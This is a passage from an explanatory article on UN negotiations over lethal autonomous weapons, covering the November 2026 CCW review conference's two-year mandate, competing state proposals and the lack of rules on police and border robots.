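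A treaty without the United States, Russia, Israel and perhaps China would leave out many of the armies that develop these weapons. It would still bind the countries that joined, including some that might otherwise buy armed robots to guard a border or fight an insurgency. The example of landmines suggests that binding these countries would be useful, since far more countries laid mines than invented them. But a government that feels threatened may refuse to give up a weapon that its neighbour keeps, and several European states have left the mine treaty for roughly that reason.

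### The two-year mandate

The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Its formal closing date was 20 November, but it ended in the early hours of the 21st. 日本時事新聞 reports that the conference's final document endorses the September elements and instructs the experts to write an instrument based on them, again by consensus and "without prejudging its nature". The experts must recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol, and report to the CCW states in 2028.

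The same news report compares the decision with the proposals that governments had made:

| Proposal or decision | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference document | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
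| Decision | Instrument of undecided nature | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The experts thus have the 2028 deadline that treaty supporters wanted and the 20 meeting days that the United States wanted. They will have to write a whole instrument in those 20 days, after their predecessors used 30 to agree on its elements. The first session begins on 1 March 2027.

The decision leaves out the word "negotiate". Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, spoke of launching the "elaboration" of an instrument, according to Anews. Delegates who argue over a text for two years are in practice negotiating it, but the omission lets opponents of a treaty say in 2028 that they never agreed to one.

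Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding instrument was still possible. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Nakamitsu and the ICRC were judging the decision by different standards. It goes further than the previous mandate, which asked only for elements, but does nothing to settle the main dispute.

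States at the conference also could not agree on an agenda or rules of procedure, so they failed to review how the convention was working while civilian casualties were rising. Since they could not adopt an agenda by consensus, they seem unlikely to agree on a binding protocol by 2028. A voluntary text, or a protocol so general that it changes little, seems more likely.

The endorsement does not change the legal duties of a soldier using an armed robot, because the elements are not binding, as Panama noted in September. They may still be useful. A military lawyer can cite them, without waiting for 2028, when asking why a gun has no limit on its hours of operation, and a government that joined the consensus would find it awkward to answer that such limits are pointless.

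### Police, borders and ground robots

The UN texts contain very little about policing. The December draft has no provision on police, borders or ground vehicles, and its rules refer throughout to armed conflict. Austria, Britain, China, France, India, Russia and the United States commented on the finished report in September, but none mentioned these subjects, which they had little reason to raise given the CCW's scope.

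The convention partly covers *borders*. It applies to a gun that one state points at another across a front line if the two are at war, but not to a robot that stops migrants or smugglers at a peaceful border, however similar the machines, because that robot is doing police work.

*Ground robots* come up mainly as examples. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, has written scenarios for autonomous weapons in the air, on land and at sea, in wars between states and in internal conflicts. It used such scenarios in four workshops for delegates during the September session, according to UNODA. Working through them is a good way to test whether "control and human judgement" can be applied in a street. But the exercises produce no rules, and all the scenarios concern armed conflict.

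The General Assembly has no such limit and can debate riots as well as wars. Heyns raised the issue of police robots there in 2014, but its recent work has mainly concerned military use. A 2023 resolution led to a report by the Secretary-General in July 2024, which WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 GA1HS Study Guide* (2025) reprints, and diplomats held informal consultations in New York in May 2025. The October 2026 resolution then called on CCW states to negotiate, which returns the issue to a forum whose treaty excludes ordinary policing.

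The *Human Rights Council* would be the natural place to discuss police weapons, as Heyns argued in 2016. He had raised autonomous weapons there in 2013, when he called for national moratoriums on them. In 2022 the Council asked its advisory committee to study the human rights effects of new technology, but only in "the military domain". The most specific UN statements on police use still come from the Human Rights Committee and independent experts such as Heyns, who can interpret the law but can't negotiate a treaty.

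Before the November conference, the UN human rights office said it doubted whether machines could make the complex assessments that international law requires, and raised concerns about accountability, Anews reports. It also warned that criminal organisations and armed groups could obtain autonomous weapons that target people unless states prohibited them. Police would be among the first to face such weapons in a city at peace, and might then ask for similar weapons themselves.

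Article 1 allows a protocol to apply outside armed conflict, which could close part of the gap. This is needed because a government that bought autonomous guns for its army could immediately lend them to its riot police. The new mandate makes such a protocol unlikely, since it asks the experts to explain how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and a single objection would be enough to exclude policing. National laws and human rights courts will probably have to limit police use first.
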